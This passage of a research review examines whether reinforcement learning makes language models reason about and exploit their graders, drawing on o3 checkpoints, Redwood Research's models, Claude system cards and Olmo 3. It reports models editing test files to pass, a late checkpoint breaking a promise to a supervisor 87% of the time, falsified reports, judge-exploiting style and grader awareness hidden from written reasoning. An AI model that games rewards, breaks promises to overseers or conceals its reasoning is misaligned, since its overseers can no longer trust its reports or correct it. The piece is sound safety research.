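Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, with documents about the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They measured three features of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever of the other three the documents set it against. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the difference in their influence changed much less. So the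 model did not merely become more easily influenced by authorities in general.

The growth was clear on short Python tasks and in an environment that tests promises, but results were mixed on two other sets of coding tasks. The researchers examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither possibility adequately explained the growth.

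The promise environment also tested behavior with more at stake than coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

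| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. An evaluation with falsified reports gave a similar result, with a small gap early and a large one late.

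The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour far more. One explanation is that the model had already learned in training to assume that graders reward finished tasks, so the documents about finishing gave it no new information.

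These results are strong evidence against a purely fixed habit in this environment, but they don't show how the disposition arose. They also come from a single training run, and a late checkpoint that follows an implanted belief about its grader may not be as good at forming such beliefs on its own.

### Sensitivity after one kind of reward hacking

The models that became more sensitive to the grader after training on reward hacking had been trained narrowly. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then used the same documents as before, which never mention test files or any other exploit.

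Both models became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences, but Kimi K2.5 changed much less than gpt-oss-120b. On short Python tasks, its average gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 2 to 15 percentage points. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to start seeking reward and reasoned about it more openly.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a constant quirk teaches only a habit. A model could have earned the reward by always editing the tests, and a model that learned only that habit should respond no more than before to a grader's preference for comprehensions. The training varied somewhat, since each problem had its own tests, but the rule for earning reward stayed the same. A likely explanation is that the models discovered they could edit the tests by reasoning about how the tests worked, and training then reinforced that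 reasoning along with the editing. A grader that rewards summaries can have the same effect when the model rarely writes them by chance.

### Awareness that the model never writes down

A model can think about its grader without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a document describing the company's tests of the model, also reports on the model's internal activity, which Anthropic translated into short descriptions using a tool called a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning, took descriptions at 50 random points in each, and had another model judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader.

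In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned one and the model never wrote about it. The true rate may be higher, because fifty points are a small part of a long episode. But the descriptions can also contain made-up details, and Anthropic doesn't rely on the pipeline for precise rates. Only 0.5% of episodes showed signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader, and that figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading.

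Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote openly about graders. In one task, it had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool and keep a certain hashtag out of the main text. It listed what "the grader probably checks", including that the text contained no hashtags. The prompt hadn't mentioned a grader, but the bare test machine and unusually detailed instructions were clues. Anthropic found no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model, although the internal signs appeared throughout training. A study of written reasoning alone might therefore have recorded a decline.

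Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, divided coding environments into those with a higher and a lower risk that the model would exploit a language-model judge. Grader awareness was much more common in the higher-risk group, and signs of exploiting the judge appeared almost only there. In that group, awareness also increased during training, both in the internal descriptions and in a separate check of the written reasoning.

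### Does suppressing the grader lower the reward?

Anthropic then compared the model's internal activity on a sentence about an assistant writing code with its activity on similar sentences that also mentioned training and grading. The difference gives a direction in the network's activity that roughly represents "I am being graded". The researchers suppressed this direction while the model worked on tasks from the higher-risk group, gently enough that output quality barely declined.

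The model's solutions changed little, but it less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of its reward that came from judging its behaviour also fell, and it fell most when the researchers suppressed the direction derived from a sentence about exploiting a judge through style.

This comes closest, of all the evidence from large models, to showing directly that reading the grader earns reward. Changing the representation of grading changed the score, whereas the other results show that models think about graders or respond to beliefs about them. This evidence still falls short in a few ways.

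The representation may work as a cue. A model could have learned one style for graded work, full of reassurance about its own conduct, and use it whenever it detects training. Suppressing the representation would then remove both the style and the reward, even if the model never inferred what a particular judge rewards. To show that the model does infer this, one would need to use judges with opposite preferences and find that its style changes to match each one.

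The drop in reward also depends on how well the model can do without the representation. In the summary example, removing the model's reading of the grader would lower the reward by 0.14 if its unpractised habit produced a summary only 30% of the time, but would not lower it at all if the habit always produced one. So Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that this model relied on a representation of grading for some of its reward, but it doesn't show that a habit could never have earned as much.

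In another experiment, Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, with more natural user messages and parts of the software that users work with. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have been driving the habits. Anthropic ran all of these analyses on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways, so the size of the effects may not carry over to the released model.

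### Olmo 3, where the effect did not appear

On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, reported an attempt to repeat the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model. Its developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which answers can be checked against a clear standard. The attempt did not replicate the increase in sensitivity to graders, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

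A null result from this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the documents didn't work. They also suspect that larger models have clearer concepts of graders and users, so a smaller model could react less to the same documents even if its training had pushed it in the same direction.

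The training also differed. According to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, an unofficial summary, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts from four domains. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for o3, but o3's training run was probably much larger and covered far more kinds of task. Olmo 3 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training beforehand, while the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training.

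With four domains, there may be only a handful of rules for earning reward. If the prompts were evenly divided, each domain would have about 25,000, which is ample practice for the model to learn a separate habit for each. The variety argument therefore predicts little growth in grader-reading here. But we would expect the same from a smaller run, a smaller model or a different starting point, so the contrast between o3 and Olmo 3 gives the variety argument very little support.

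Olmo did change in a related way. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often the model wrote that it was being evaluated. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, preference training lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again.

Comments about being evaluated therefore became more common during a kind of training that, on vigji's evidence, didn't make the model more responsive to its grader's preferences. If both results hold, neither the comments nor the responsiveness can be used to measure the other. A model may recognise a test without adapting its answers to the grader's preferences, or it may have learned to make such comments from examples.

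### Rival explanations for the growth

Varied graders are one of several possible causes, and most of the others would have been present in the same training runs.

**Concepts from pretraining.** A model can hardly reason about graders without some idea of what they are, and o3's pretraining text evidently supplied ideas about evaluation. In several alignment evaluations, o3 mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything to do with tests or deception. But the early and late checkpoints had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why reasoning about graders grew between them. The contrastive experiments gave both checkpoints the same information about the grader, and the late one acted on it much more, which partly separates having the knowledge from using it. No study has removed text about graders from a model's pretraining data and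 then repeated the reinforcement learning.

**Prompts that reveal the grading.** A model can infer from a bare test machine or an oddly precise list of requirements that something will check its work. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts from ordinary internal use, which suggests that such clues matter. Its edited prompts, the closest thing to a controlled test, reduced awareness only modestly, but Anthropic tried them on a model that was already trained. Training a fresh copy on the edited prompts from the start might have reduced awareness much more, because the model would have had fewer chances to learn that thinking about graders leads to higher reward.

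**Harder tasks** could plausibly lead models to think about the grader more, even when there is only one grader. When a model can't yet solve a problem, thinking about what the grader checks may be the quickest way to a better score. Habits also take longer to form when every answer needs fresh work. OpenAI showed only that longer reasoning didn't account for the rise in the log evaluation. That doesn't rule out difficulty, because a task can be hard without making the reasoning longer. Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on easy and hard tasks and compared how often they think about the grader.

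**The amount of training** is the explanation that a comparison has come closest to isolating. Bharadwaj and Kirk point to Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining and the same data in every later stage. The newer version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, with no new tasks or graders, and its written awareness of being evaluated roughly doubled.

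The comparison involves only one pair of models, and being aware of evaluation is not the same as reasoning about the grader. More training also makes a trait grow only if some pressure favors it, though even constant pressure can keep it growing for a long time. In o3, the rise from 2% to 20.6% multiplied the odds by about 13. If the odds kept growing at that rate, another equally long stretch of training would raise the share to about 77%. A steep rise late in a run is therefore not evidence that the graders had become more varied.

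**Graders that a model can exploit.** Grader awareness in Claude was concentrated in the coding environments where exploiting a judge was easiest, and Redwood Research's models became much more sensitive to their grader after learning to cheat. Both results suggest that awareness grows where the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended, but other differences may explain them. Anthropic's higher-risk environments also had different prompts and aims, and Højmark and colleagues compared Redwood Research's models with the originals, not with copies trained on the same tasks but unable to edit the tests. In o3, OpenAI saw metagaming rise even though successful reward hacking in training remained very rare. As Meinke stresses, a model can think about its reward and still solve the task as intended.

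The strongest argument that variety among graders is the cause is how widely the reasoning spread. In o3, metagaming increased in alignment evaluations that had played no part in the training, and the grader's influence extended from coding style to honesty. A general tendency to consider what earns reward would explain this spread better than a collection of separate habits, each tied to a familiar grader. Many different training environments could have strengthened that tendency, and for this reason Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to favour it.

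But their experiment followed one model through one run, in which the amount of training increased and the mix of graders may or may not have changed. The cheating models also became similarly sensitive under a single rule for earning reward. Varied graders may well speed up the growth, but they don't seem necessary for it.

To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of updates, and change only the number of conflicting rules used to score the answers. They could then use the contrastive documents to measure how much each copy responded to beliefs about its grader. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, could help them find the cause of any difference. They should also train some copies with the same rules but no clue to which one applies. If those copies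 came to read their graders just as much, the benefit of telling graders apart could not be the reason.
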